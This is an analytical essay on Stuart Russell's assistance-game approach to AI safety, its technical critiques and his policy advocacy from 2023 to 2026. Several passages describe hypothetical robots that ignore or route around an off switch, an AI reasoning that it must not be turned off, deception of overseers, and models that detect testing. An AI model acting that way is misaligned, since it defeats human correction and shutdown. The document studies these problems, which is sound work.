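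A robot that is 90% sure its owner will like a hotel stops asking her if she errs more than about once in 80 decisions. This assumes she errs at the same rate whatever the hotel, which overstates the problem. People are more likely to misjudge a hotel that is barely worth booking than one they would hate, and mistakes about the first kind do little harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible person this way, with a logistic curve like the one in RLHF. Even so, the surer the robot is, the better its owner's judgment has to be for it to keep asking.

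The robot in the last row is more worrying. Like the earlier robot that put the hotel's value between 0 and 60, it is uncertain but has ruled out harm, so it gains nothing by asking an owner who never makes mistakes. If the owner makes any mistakes, asking is worse than booking, because the robot can interpret a refusal only as an error. It then books the room even if the hotel is actually worth −30 to her.

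A bad prior can also leave a person unable to correct a robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives the example of a robot helping someone build one of two shapes out of blocks. If the robot interprets her moves by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, it builds that shape whichever block she places next.

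### A minus sign

The best-known technical criticism of the off-switch result came soon after it. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens if the programmers make a mistake in the part of the machine that represents human preferences. An off switch is meant for occasions when something has gone wrong, so a proof that it works when everything else is right offers little reassurance.

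In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52*θ*. The preference parameter *θ* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign. A robot with this error calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it about *θ*.

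In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and *θ* is 1. The human loses 50 in each of these cases, which lowers the average value of the game by 2.5. All the other cases together can add at most 1.45, so she would be better off without the robot.

Carey then gives her an off switch, which she can use after the robot has started on the risky course but before it does any harm. The faulty robot ignores the switch because it values being off at 0 and carrying on at 2 or more. It is still uncertain about *θ* and still tries to maximise her reward, but its uncertainty doesn't include the possibility that carrying on would harm her.

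He tries several repairs. If engineers wire the robot so that it has to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. She gets 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot avoids the place where the switch works if there is a way round it. If engineers reward the robot for shutting down, a sound robot also shuts down and is useless. They could instead compensate it for shutting down with exactly the reward it expects to lose. This works if the detour reduces the robot's reward even slightly, but fails if the detour brings a slight gain, such as being able to use the switch's parts for something else.

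Russell's group had already considered a check for bad models, in which the robot would obey every order for a while and see whether its model predicted those orders. If the predictions were poor, it would go on obeying. Carey answers with a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot predicts perfectly that the human will choose that action, so it passes the check and then does the bad one forever.

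OpenAI once made almost the same mistake as the stray minus sign. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that a change to their code reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the original model. The model still wrote fluent English, but it was now being trained to get the lowest ratings it could. Since the instructions told people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, it soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished. This did no harm, because the model could only produce text and the researchers could fix the code and start again.

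Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He wants a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. He thinks such a system could be described within the framework of assistance games. This seems right, and it makes the design less distinctive, because a company that has to build a reliable switch anyway has less need of a machine designed to let people switch it off. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long research agenda, accepts his result as a limit on what uncertainty about the reward can achieve.

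### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported Carey's research, made a more general objection. The robot lets people switch it off because it can learn something from their decision. A very capable machine might learn so much about people that it could learn nothing more from their decisions. Once it had "fully updated" in this way, it would have no reason to defer.

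This does no harm if the machine has learned the truth. But if it started with the wrong possibilities, or misinterprets how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, it will grow confident in a false conclusion as it gathers evidence, and stop deferring when people most need to correct it. A contributor to *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, a forum discussion, reports a critic's view that uncertainty is therefore "a red herring". Somebody still has to specify how the machine should infer the right goal from watching people, which is as hard as specifying the goal.

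Supporters of the design reasonably reply that a machine should not always defer. If a toddler presses the switch of a self-driving car on a motorway, the car ought to keep going, and it can judge this correctly only if it knows enough about what people want. They also point out that the theorem never guaranteed deference from a machine that is certain.

Another reply is that the machine need never become certain. People's preferences change, and Russell would give some probability to every preference that is logically possible. Carey's paper shows that reasoning about every possible set of values in every possible world takes far too much computation. Engineers will therefore use shortcuts, and a shortcut may leave out the possibility that turns out to matter.

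The most useful reply is that learning takes time. While the machine is still unsure, it will accept correction, which gives people a chance to find and fix the errors in its model. A machine with a fixed objective does not give people even that chance. But this reply makes uncertainty about the objective a safeguard only for the early period, and Russell had offered that uncertainty as a foundation for machines much more intelligent than people.

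### What it would have cost to build

These arguments probably had little influence on what companies built. Most engineers never reached the problem of fully updated deference, because they could not have built a useful assistance game.

The first obstacle was computation. In the original method for solving the game, a single planner decides what the human would do for every possible value of *θ*, the human's preferences. With five actions and 20 possible sets of preferences, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations at each step. In 2018, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the human already knows *θ*. The robot still has to plan over its own future beliefs, which is hard even in small problems. RLHF, by comparison, needs one number for each answer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and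 colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, wrote in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that researchers had still explored assistance games only in simple settings.

The robot also needs to know how people's behaviour relates to their preferences. RLHF can use the crude logistic formula because it only has to model a simple act, choosing the better of two answers. An assistance game needs a model of everything a person might do while the robot is working. In AXRP (2020), Shah discussed his attempt to have a neural network learn both people's biases and their goals from their behaviour. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network planned imprecisely, and this outweighed the benefit.

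People may not know what they want, either. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's account of a 2017 internship at Russell's center, calls it "very weird" that the mathematics assumes they do. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a person who is still learning which of several options she likes while a robot chooses for her. In simulations, a robot with the correct model of how she learns could help her, but one that mistook her early experiments for settled preferences could leave her worse off than with no robot.

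Meanwhile, language models were acquiring much of what Russell's stories required without any of this machinery. A model trained on a large part of the internet has processed countless examples of people accepting tea when there is no coffee. Shah said on TalkRL that he could not write a program to recognise irony, but that a model trained on enough text might pick up the concept, and developers could then use it in a reward. Language models also made it harder to see where Russell's design would fit. In a planning program, engineers can replace a fixed objective with a distribution over objectives, but a language model has no such component to replace. Training selects a network that behaves well on the examples. That network might or might not be unsure what people want, and engineers had no way to specify which.

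In 2022, the year InstructGPT came out, Russell was still predicting that the field would move away from large networks trained end to end. Shah had by then left Berkeley for DeepMind. He told TalkRL that he still thought AI systems should reason as assistance games suggest and that he would keep arguing for this there, but that he didn't plan to do more work on the mathematics.

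## Testimony to the United States Senate, 2023

On 25 July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard from Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. All three had signed a one-sentence statement in May that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Senators were drafting rules for AI at the time, and the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, wanted to use the hearing to write "real laws, enforceable laws".

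Russell's written testimony takes up about 20 pages of the official record, compared with 14 for Bengio and six for Amodei. He had enough room to explain his whole argument to senators who could act on it.

### From wrong objectives to unknown ones

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* introduces the standard model on its second page, as part of a history of the field. Russell first presents the model as a success. He credits it with a good part of the technological progress of the twentieth century, then lists what AI achieved with it, including a draughts program that learned to beat its creator.

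Russell criticises the standard model much later, in a single paragraph. He calls the King Midas problem its "most obvious failure mode", gives his usual example of social media, and adds that more intelligent machines might resist interference and deceive people. He then says the situation with large language models is worse, because "we don't even know what their objectives are".

Russell had explained why a few pages earlier. A language model learns to imitate the way people write, and people write to achieve goals such as winning an argument, selling a product or persuading someone to marry them. A model trained on several languages learns to keep them separate. Russell thinks it may also learn a separate "mode" for each human goal, and that something in a conversation may activate one of them.

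His example is a long conversation in February 2023 between Kevin Roose of the New York Times and "Sydney", the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The chatbot wrote that it loved Roose and that he did not love his wife, and it kept returning to the subject when he tried to discuss garden rakes. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can behave in ways its makers did not intend, but weaker evidence that it has goals. A program that continues text might write the same lines only because the conversation had begun to resemble a love story. Russell first writes that language models "may be forming their own objectives", but later writes that nobody knows what goals they have acquired, which assumes they have some.

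He also says that these models are simply trained to imitate people, although he has already described how OpenAI used RLHF to improve ChatGPT's answers. A learned reward can be wrong too, so the chatbots of 2023 could have the King Midas problem as well as goals that nobody had chosen.

Russell's criticism had shifted from wrong objectives to unknown ones, which weakens its connection to his design. Engineers can build a machine to treat an objective they wrote as evidence about what people want, but they can't do this with a goal that a network has picked up from text and that they can't find. The theorems about assistance games apply to a machine that is uncertain what people want, and they don't help when people are uncertain what goals the machine has. Russell saw no obvious fix except to stop treating language models in their present form as a good route to general-purpose AI. He thought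 this unlikely while investors were putting billions of dollars a month into them.

However, unknown objectives are easier for legislators to address. Governments already require companies to test medicines and aircraft before selling them, and a senator can ask for the same requirement for chatbots without having an opinion on how engineers should represent human preferences.

### Bengio's contracts and Amodei's tests

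Bengio (2023) gave the hearing's fullest account of badly specified objectives. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* compares giving a machine a goal to writing a contract. Nobody can list every circumstance in a contract, so the other party can keep to its letter while defeating its purpose. Bengio points out that any lawmaker has seen citizens and corporations do the same to a law. A machine might fully understand what its designers meant and still follow what they wrote.

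Bengio also answers LeCun's 2019 argument, made on Facebook, that engineers can correct objectives as problems appear. He says that people tend to close loopholes only after someone has exploited them, and that with a powerful enough machine a single loophole could do irreparable harm. He adds that a machine might conclude that it must not be turned off if it is to achieve its goal. Here he links to a 2017 conference paper, apparently the one on off switches by Russell and his colleagues. He uses it to show that the danger is real computer science, but does not mention the paper's remedy.

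Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, was most worried about biological attacks. He expected that within two or three years AI might be able to supply the missing steps in a large-scale one. He regarded loss of control as a longer-term risk, too abstract to address directly through policy, and suggested dealing with nearer risks as practice for it. He did not criticise fixed objectives, but he too wanted the law to require new models to pass safety tests before release, and accepted that this might slow AI development substantially.

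Russell and Amodei supported overlapping rules for different reasons. This made the rules easier to support, but it also let senators adopt them without considering Russell's reasons.

### What Russell asked for

Russell admitted that two obvious kinds of regulation were not yet possible. Nobody knew how to write a rule that would ban only the systems that threaten human survival. Governments also could not make companies follow an approved safe design, as they can with nuclear reactors, because researchers had not produced one. In 2022 he had argued that researchers had to agree on such designs first, so that policymakers would have something concrete to regulate, but a year later he asked Congress to begin regulating without them.

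The table lists his main proposals.

| Proposal | What it involves | Russell's reason or comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and registration | Licences for companies; a register of hardware, software and possibly large training runs | American restaurants need about ten permits, yet about 50,000 new ones open every year |
| Right to know | An absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine | Machines can impersonate people |
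| Removal from the market | Withdrawal of systems that copy themselves, break into other computers, defame real people or help with biological weapons | Companies had promised the White House only to "give significant attention" to unacceptable behaviour |
| Termination | A working way to shut down a system and all its copies, which the provider must use if, for example, the system replicates itself | The Center for AI and Digital Policy had proposed it in 2018 |
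| A federal agency | A body with expertise in AI and the power to make rules | AI changes too fast for Congress to keep up by passing laws |
| International coordination | A coordinating body for all the major countries | Countries have reached agreements on CFCs and nuclear safety |
| Research funding | More federal money, and perhaps an international organisation comparable to CERN | Foundations and private donors pay for most safety research |
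| Hardware controls | Computers that run only software shown to be safe | Very few factories can make advanced chips |

He also wanted researchers to have access to social media companies' data and repeated his call for a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people.

Russell meant removal from the market to protect the public and to change how companies design their systems. He told the subcommittee that no government agency could match what companies were spending on AI. But a company might go out of business if its product had to stay off the market until it could show that the offence would never happen again. It would therefore have a strong reason to spend its own money on understanding its systems, or on redesigning them so that it could. This is a clever way to encourage better designs without specifying one, but its effect depends on what companies find cheapest. A company could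 prevent a good deal of defamation with a filter that blocks discussion of real people, without understanding its model any better.

Despite its resemblance to the off-switch game, the termination requirement would put a duty on the company rather than give the machine a reason to accept being switched off. It is closer to the separate shutdown module that Carey had recommended when he criticised the off-switch theorem. Such a shutdown mechanism would work on the chatbots of 2023, but Russell's own argument implies that a much more capable machine might try to disable it.

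Russell's most ambitious proposal concerned hardware. He wanted computers to refuse any program not known to be safe, whereas present-day computers run any program they don't recognise as malicious. Rules built into chips would be harder to evade than a law about software, because criminals can't easily build a chip factory that costs tens of billions of dollars. At first, a chip might check only that an authorised company had signed the program. Ideally, every program would come with a mathematical proof of its own safety, which the chip could check quickly. Computer scientists already had a technique for this, called proof-carrying code, though few people used it.

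Before the chips could enforce a definition of safety, someone would have to decide what the proof should establish. Russell had just said that nobody could write down a useful safety criterion for the risk that worried him most.

### Footnote 43

Russell's own design, assistance games, appears near the end of his testimony, in a list of four lines of research on systems that are "safe by design". He gives it as an example of methods for learning human preferences, along with RLHF and constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles. The other three lines are systems that can reason only in provably sound ways, systems built from well-understood logical or probabilistic parts, and the formal verification of software.

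Footnote 43, to the first item, cites *Human Compatible* and describes assistance games as a general theoretical framework for provably safe and beneficial AI, with RLHF as a special case. But Russell adds that the technology is "far from sufficiently well developed" for governments to require companies to use it.

That assessment was honest, and it explains why Russell did not ask Congress to require assistance games. His claim about RLHF supports them less than it appears to. A few pages earlier, he had compared RLHF and constitutional AI to nuclear reactors that leak radioactivity continuously and "explode frequently". If his framework includes a method that bad, belonging to the framework does not make a system safe. The safety has to come from features that RLHF lacks, such as continuing to learn what people want while the system acts, and the testimony does not describe those features.

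Russell never says in the text that a machine should be uncertain about its objective. He mentions uncertainty when discussing the methods researchers developed in the 1990s for handling imperfect information, and experts' disagreement about how intelligent ChatGPT is. He cites *Human Compatible* in four footnotes, but three of them concern jobs, people's growing dependence on machines, and ways of losing control.

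Senators could therefore learn from the testimony that fixed objectives are dangerous and that some researchers are trying to teach machines human preferences, but not the idea that connects the two. Russell may have thought the subcommittee had no use for that idea, since Congress can't write a probability distribution into law. But he included Andrey Markov's 1913 study of letters in *Eugene Onegin*, and a paragraph on why a machine should ask before acting would have added little length.

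### What the senators took up

Russell's spoken statement was shorter and made the same choices. It had two sentences on fixed objectives and two on the unknown objectives of language models, and it did not mention the standard model or assistance games. He compared Turing's 1951 warning that machines would take control to an email from aliens announcing their arrival, which got the reply, "Humanity is currently out of the office." He ended by predicting that researchers would eventually develop provably safe and beneficial AI, "which can then be mandated".

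The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of the hearing, shows what interested the senators. Blumenthal liked the email, which he called a siren, and then asked about the next election. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked videos and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and musicians' livelihoods. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked how much of Anthropic belonged to Google, what would happen to the chip supply if China invaded Taiwan, and why contractors in Kenya had earned as little as $1.46 an hour to work on ChatGPT. A press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), highlights the same subjects. In more than two hours, no senator asked about the King Midas problem or how to build a machine without a fixed objective.

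Senator Klobuchar came closest to Russell's argument about fixed objectives when she asked why researchers need data from social media companies. Russell replied that recommendation systems can shift the opinions of hundreds of millions of people, probably without anyone intending it, and said he had spent three years negotiating with a large platform that then backed out. He had used recommendation systems in *Human Compatible* to explain why fixed objectives go wrong, but at the hearing he used them to argue for access to data.

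Blumenthal then asked whether countermeasures against out-of-control AI were humanly possible. Russell said he favoured mathematical guarantees. As an example of progress, he said that nuclear designers once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and now had to show no more than once in ten million. He then recommended recalls and safer hardware. He did not mention assistance games, although the question was a natural opportunity to do so.

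Russell's warning had much more success. Blumenthal spoke of human extinction, and of an AI system that might decide by itself to poison Washington's water supply. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a forum post, describes the attention to existential risk as surprising. But Blumenthal worried about a device "programmed to resist any turning off", whereas Russell had always argued that a machine might resist without anyone programming it to.

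Blumenthal took up two of Russell's proposals while questioning the witnesses. He credited Russell with the termination requirement, which he said Microsoft called "safety brakes", and Amodei agreed that it made sense. Blumenthal also liked the idea of recalls, but as a former state attorney general he remembered how often consumers ignored them, and he wanted an agency with the power to enforce them. In his opening statement, he had already presented licensing, independent testing, labels for AI and data for researchers as ideas on which the two parties were beginning to agree. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record therefore shows that Russell supported those ideas but did not introduce them.

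### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law about six weeks later. The outline had five parts, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: licensing by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Companies that developed sophisticated models or models for high-risk uses would have to register, according to *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump. *Oversight of AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the oversight body could audit companies and that people could sue companies that harmed them.

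Russell's list included licensing and a new regulator, but Blumenthal had favoured them before Russell spoke. Neither termination nor removal from the market had its own heading, and none of the five parts was about how a machine should treat its objective.

The framework was not yet a bill. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). A year later, AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, still listed the framework as not enacted (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023).

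### Was licensing premature?

A regulator needs a standard for refusing a licence, and in 2023 it was hard to say what that standard should be. CSET pointed out that proper licensing would first require key definitions. Amodei told the subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and that rules would be "a rubber stamp" unless somebody could measure the risks. Russell joked that there are far more regulations about sandwiches than about AI, but his comparisons do not help here because food inspectors know what makes a sandwich dangerous.

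Licensing could also protect the companies that already dominate the market. If compliance cost $2 million a year, it would take 2% of the budget of a company spending $100 million, roughly what Bengio said it cost to train a large model, but half the budget of a start-up spending $4 million. Hawley's nightmare was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI, and a licence only they could afford would make that more likely. Blumenthal added that agencies often become captives of the industries they regulate.

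The supporters of licensing had partial answers. Blumenthal wanted private lawsuits as a check on a captured agency. Bengio proposed registering only systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and requiring many of the licensed organisations to serve the public. A threshold would spare universities and small firms. The rules would at first mostly burden the few large companies able to train such systems, but later they would also burden anyone trying to catch up. Russell himself saw the difficulty, and argued that one advantage of programs that carry their own proofs of safety was that they would not need "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities".

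The complaint about timing applies less to removing bad systems from the market, because the regulator only has to recognise bad behaviour when it happens. But Russell's rule against defamation, strictly enforced, would have required OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot in the world. His testimony includes cases in which ChatGPT falsely reported that an American law professor had committed sexual harassment and that an Australian mayor had been to court for bribery and lost. He told the senators that developers might say such mistakes are too hard to prevent, but that this "is no excuse."

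### The December statement

On 6 December 2023, Russell submitted a shorter statement to a Senate forum called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) repeats the July paragraph on the King Midas problem almost word for word. The paragraph begins "Within the standard model of AI", but this time Russell does not explain what the standard model is. He also does not mention assistance games, and he refers readers to his July testimony for research directions.

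His criticism shifted between July, when he wrote that the objectives machines pursue are "of course, provided by us", and December, when he wrote that they are "typically provided by us". He also included the exception in his introductory account of AI, explaining that companies train language models to imitate people and cannot determine what objectives result.

Russell now argued mainly that developers should have to show regulators that a system is safe before releasing it. He had said this in July too, but most of the specific requirements he proposed then applied after a system had misbehaved. Since "safe" was too vague, he asked at minimum for proofs that a system would not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. A system that crossed one of these "red lines", as he called them, would have to be shut down and withdrawn. Every copy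 of an open-source model would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator terminate it.

These proofs would establish much less than Russell had originally aimed for, which was a proof that a machine leaves people better off. A system that never crosses a red line could still pursue the wrong objective and do harm that no red line covers. Russell acknowledged that the requirements were necessary for safety but not sufficient.

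Russell's proposed rules would have required proofs about systems that, by his own account, nobody understood. Taken literally, the rules would have kept every large language model off the market until researchers learned how such models work or built something else. Russell seems to have accepted this. In July he had written of companies unable to show that their systems were safe, "If that's not possible, so be it." He expected the rules to make developers do more research on predictable and controllable systems, which would help to make AI provably beneficial.

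## Red lines and risk thresholds, 2024 to 2026

The "red lines" in Russell's December 2023 statement had already appeared in a joint declaration that October. Russell convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, with Yoshua Bengio and two scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang.

The declaration appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The participants asked governments to define red lines and to require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross these lines. Russell said that developers who could not do so could not build or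 deploy their systems, "full stop."

Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, two of the four inventors of the assistance game, both signed. The signatories asked for systems "demonstrably aligned with their designer's intent" and with appropriate norms and values, but they did not ask for machines that are unsure what that intent is. This is understandable because scientists from several countries had to agree on the text, and people can agree that no machine should copy itself without permission while disagreeing completely about how to build one that won't.

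### Five red lines

The scientists wrote their first list at a second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed that no AI system should:

- be capable of making copies or better versions of itself unless people have expressly agreed and helped;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
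- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

The last item protects the rest, since a regulator who relies on tests needs trustworthy results. The second is the hardest to apply. Even an assistant that asks for access to its owner's calendar is gaining a little influence, so someone has to decide what "unduly" means.

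The second red line also shows how the demand had changed. In *Human Compatible*, Russell argued that a machine seeks power because it has a fixed objective, and he proposed changing how the machine treats that objective. In Beijing, he and his colleagues called for a ban on power-seeking without asking for that change.

They put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". In December, Russell had asked for proofs at minimum. Because of the word "or", a company with a large language model could meet the requirement with good test results, which are much weaker evidence than a proof.

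Senior Chinese officials met the scientists on the second day and were enthusiastic, according to the press release *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. At the third dialogue, in Venice, the group repeated that developers must demonstrate to their national authorities that systems will not cross the red lines (IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*). *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quotes a claim that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the dialogues' statements when writing policy. The claim may be true, but it comes from the organisers' own publicity.

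### California

Russell accepted much less in an actual bill. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which would have required companies that train very large models to test them for dangerous capabilities and keep the ability to shut them down completely. That August, Russell and Bengio joined Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Lawrence Lessig, who teaches law at Harvard, in calling the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024).

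The four professors reassured the state's leaders that companies would not need a licence or other permission from a government agency before training a model. A year earlier, Russell had asked the US Senate to require licences. He had good reason to compromise, since the bill kept the termination requirement, but he was now recommending it partly because it did not require licences.

Opponents still thought the bill went too far. A coalition of business groups and think tanks wrote that it would do "everything to undercut" California's lead in AI (R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) asked whether regulation should depend on a model's development cost and computation or on its actual risks. Actual risks are the better criterion in principle, because a small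 model in a hospital can do more harm than a large one that writes poems. But a regulator can check how much a company spent on computing, and nobody had a comparable way to measure the risks.

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but has no shutdown requirement. Russell supported it, and a California Senate press release quotes him as saying that researchers and company leaders agree AI could cause catastrophes in the near future. He also signed a letter with Hinton, Bengio and colleagues in favour of SB 813, another California bill. By November 2026 he was unimpressed with the result, telling an audience in India that the United States had only "a few state-specific disclosure requirements" (Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*).

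### The appeal at the United Nations

Russell had meanwhile become president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The association held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris in February 2025 and issued a ten-point call to action just before a government summit in the same city (Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025)). More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended its second conference, at UNESCO a year later (Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026)).

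His centre at Berkeley also helped to organise a much larger appeal. On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. The signatories urged governments to agree on enforceable international red lines by the end of 2026. The Global Call's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations as signatories at the launch. The campaign's website later listed more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations.

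Gizmodo made fun of the call for leaving governments to decide what the red lines should be. The organisers did this deliberately and offered only examples. Global Call for AI Red Lines lists several that Russell had campaigned for, including bans on autonomous weapons, on machines that pose as people, on systems that replicate without permission, and on systems that nobody can immediately terminate. Others concern mass surveillance and the safety of children, but none of the examples concerns how a machine should treat its objective.

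The call was so open that people and organisations with very different aims could sign it. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, signed it, as did the Chinese developer Z.ai, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the textbook.

Russell still wanted a different kind of machine, although the call didn't ask governments to choose one. At the launch briefing, he said companies could comply by not building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as capable as people in every relevant way, until they knew how to make it safe. He said they would have to choose "a different technology path", just as nuclear engineers did not build power stations until they had some idea how to stop them exploding (The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*).

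The deadline was very ambitious. In November 2026, governments at the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons gave their experts two more years to work on just one of the examples.

### One in ten million

A red line forbids a behaviour outright, such as a model copying itself, but no finite number of tests can show that a model will never do it. A regulator who relies on tests therefore has to decide how much remaining risk to accept, which means setting a risk threshold. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds of their own. These mostly concern what a model can do, such as carry out a serious cyberattack, rather than how likely a disaster is.

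Russell wanted the risk from AI to be stated as a probability. At an event alongside India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, he said that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. He said that some AI companies put the risk of human extinction from their technology at 10–20%, and that engineers at such companies had told him 60 or 70%. Mint (2026) quotes him as concluding, "So we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million."

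This factor is too large. Dividing 10% by the nuclear limit of one in 10 million gives 1 million, and dividing 70% by it gives 7 million. Even certain extinction would be only 10 million times the limit. In November Russell told NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* that company heads' estimates ran from 10% to 50%. Those figures would give a factor of 1 to 5 million, so he may have made a tenfold error.

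The comparison also sets an annual nuclear limit against extinction estimates with no stated period. If a total risk *p* is spread evenly over *n* years, the risk in each year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*). The table gives each estimate's annual risk as a multiple of the nuclear limit, using 20 years as an example.

| Estimated risk of extinction | If it all falls in one year | If it is spread over 20 years |
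|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 million | 53,000 |
| 20% | 2 million | 111,000 |
| 70% | 7 million | 584,000 |

The nuclear limit applies to each plant, whereas the estimates for AI cover the whole industry. If 400 plants each just met the limit, the chance of at least one failure in a given year would be about 1 in 25,000. A 10% risk of extinction spread over 20 years gives an annual risk about 130 times as high. The acceptable risk of extinction should also be far lower than that of a nuclear accident, which would not kill everyone. Russell's conclusion therefore holds by a wide margin even after this correction, provided that the estimates of AI risk are meaningful.

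These estimates of extinction risk may not mean much. Nuclear engineers calculate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, while a 10% or 70% chance of extinction is somebody's opinion. Engineers who discuss extinction with Russell are probably also more worried than their colleagues. But Russell reasonably replies that some of the estimates come from the AI companies. If an aircraft maker gave its new airliner a 10% chance of crashing, regulators would ground it without waiting for a better estimate.

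A developer would find it just as hard to show that the risk is acceptably low. Suppose that tests of a model are independent and each one either goes well or ends in disaster. To be 95% confident that the chance of disaster is below one in 10 million, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a disaster, because (1 − 10⁻⁷)^30,000,000 is about 5%. The tests might also mislead. According to Common Dreams, Bengio told a UN meeting in July 2026 that the most advanced models can recognise when people are testing them. Amodei had described to the Senate how difficult it is to measure risk, and a numerical limit adds to that difficulty.

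Russell does not expect today's systems to meet a risk threshold. He said in New Delhi that training language models on vast amounts of text is "intrinsically unsafe" and that adding safety afterwards "absolutely doesn't work". A threshold would therefore have much the same effect as the proofs he had proposed to the Senate, keeping the most capable models off the market for now.

### Slowing down, or stopping at a barrier

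In September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay in favour of slowing AI development. Russell told NDTV that Amodei had been driving towards a cliff at 60 miles an hour and was now proposing 40. Russell wanted "a barrier across the track", which developers could pass only by demonstrating the necessary safety properties, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines have to. He said that Amodei was really asking for this too.

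The metaphor slightly understates the value of slowing down. In 2026 nobody could yet say exactly what an AI company should have to demonstrate to pass the barrier, and a slower pace would give researchers more time to work that out. But Russell is right that slowing down doesn't establish when to stop.

He also rejected the argument that safety rules hold back progress. In February he pointed out that technology executives fly to meetings on regulated aeroplanes and then complain about regulation (Hindustan Times' *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*). In November he told people who worried about losing to China that Chinese companies already need licences and must pass government tests to get them.

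His case for a barrier did not depend on a particular forecast. In February he doubted that larger language models would reach human-level intelligence, and expected the investment bubble to burst unless there were new breakthroughs. By November he was citing forecasts of AGI between 2027 and 2030. According to the Hindustan Times, he attributed these dates to company leaders and said that, as an outsider, he did not know where the leading edge was. Mint, however, gives one to four years as his own estimate.

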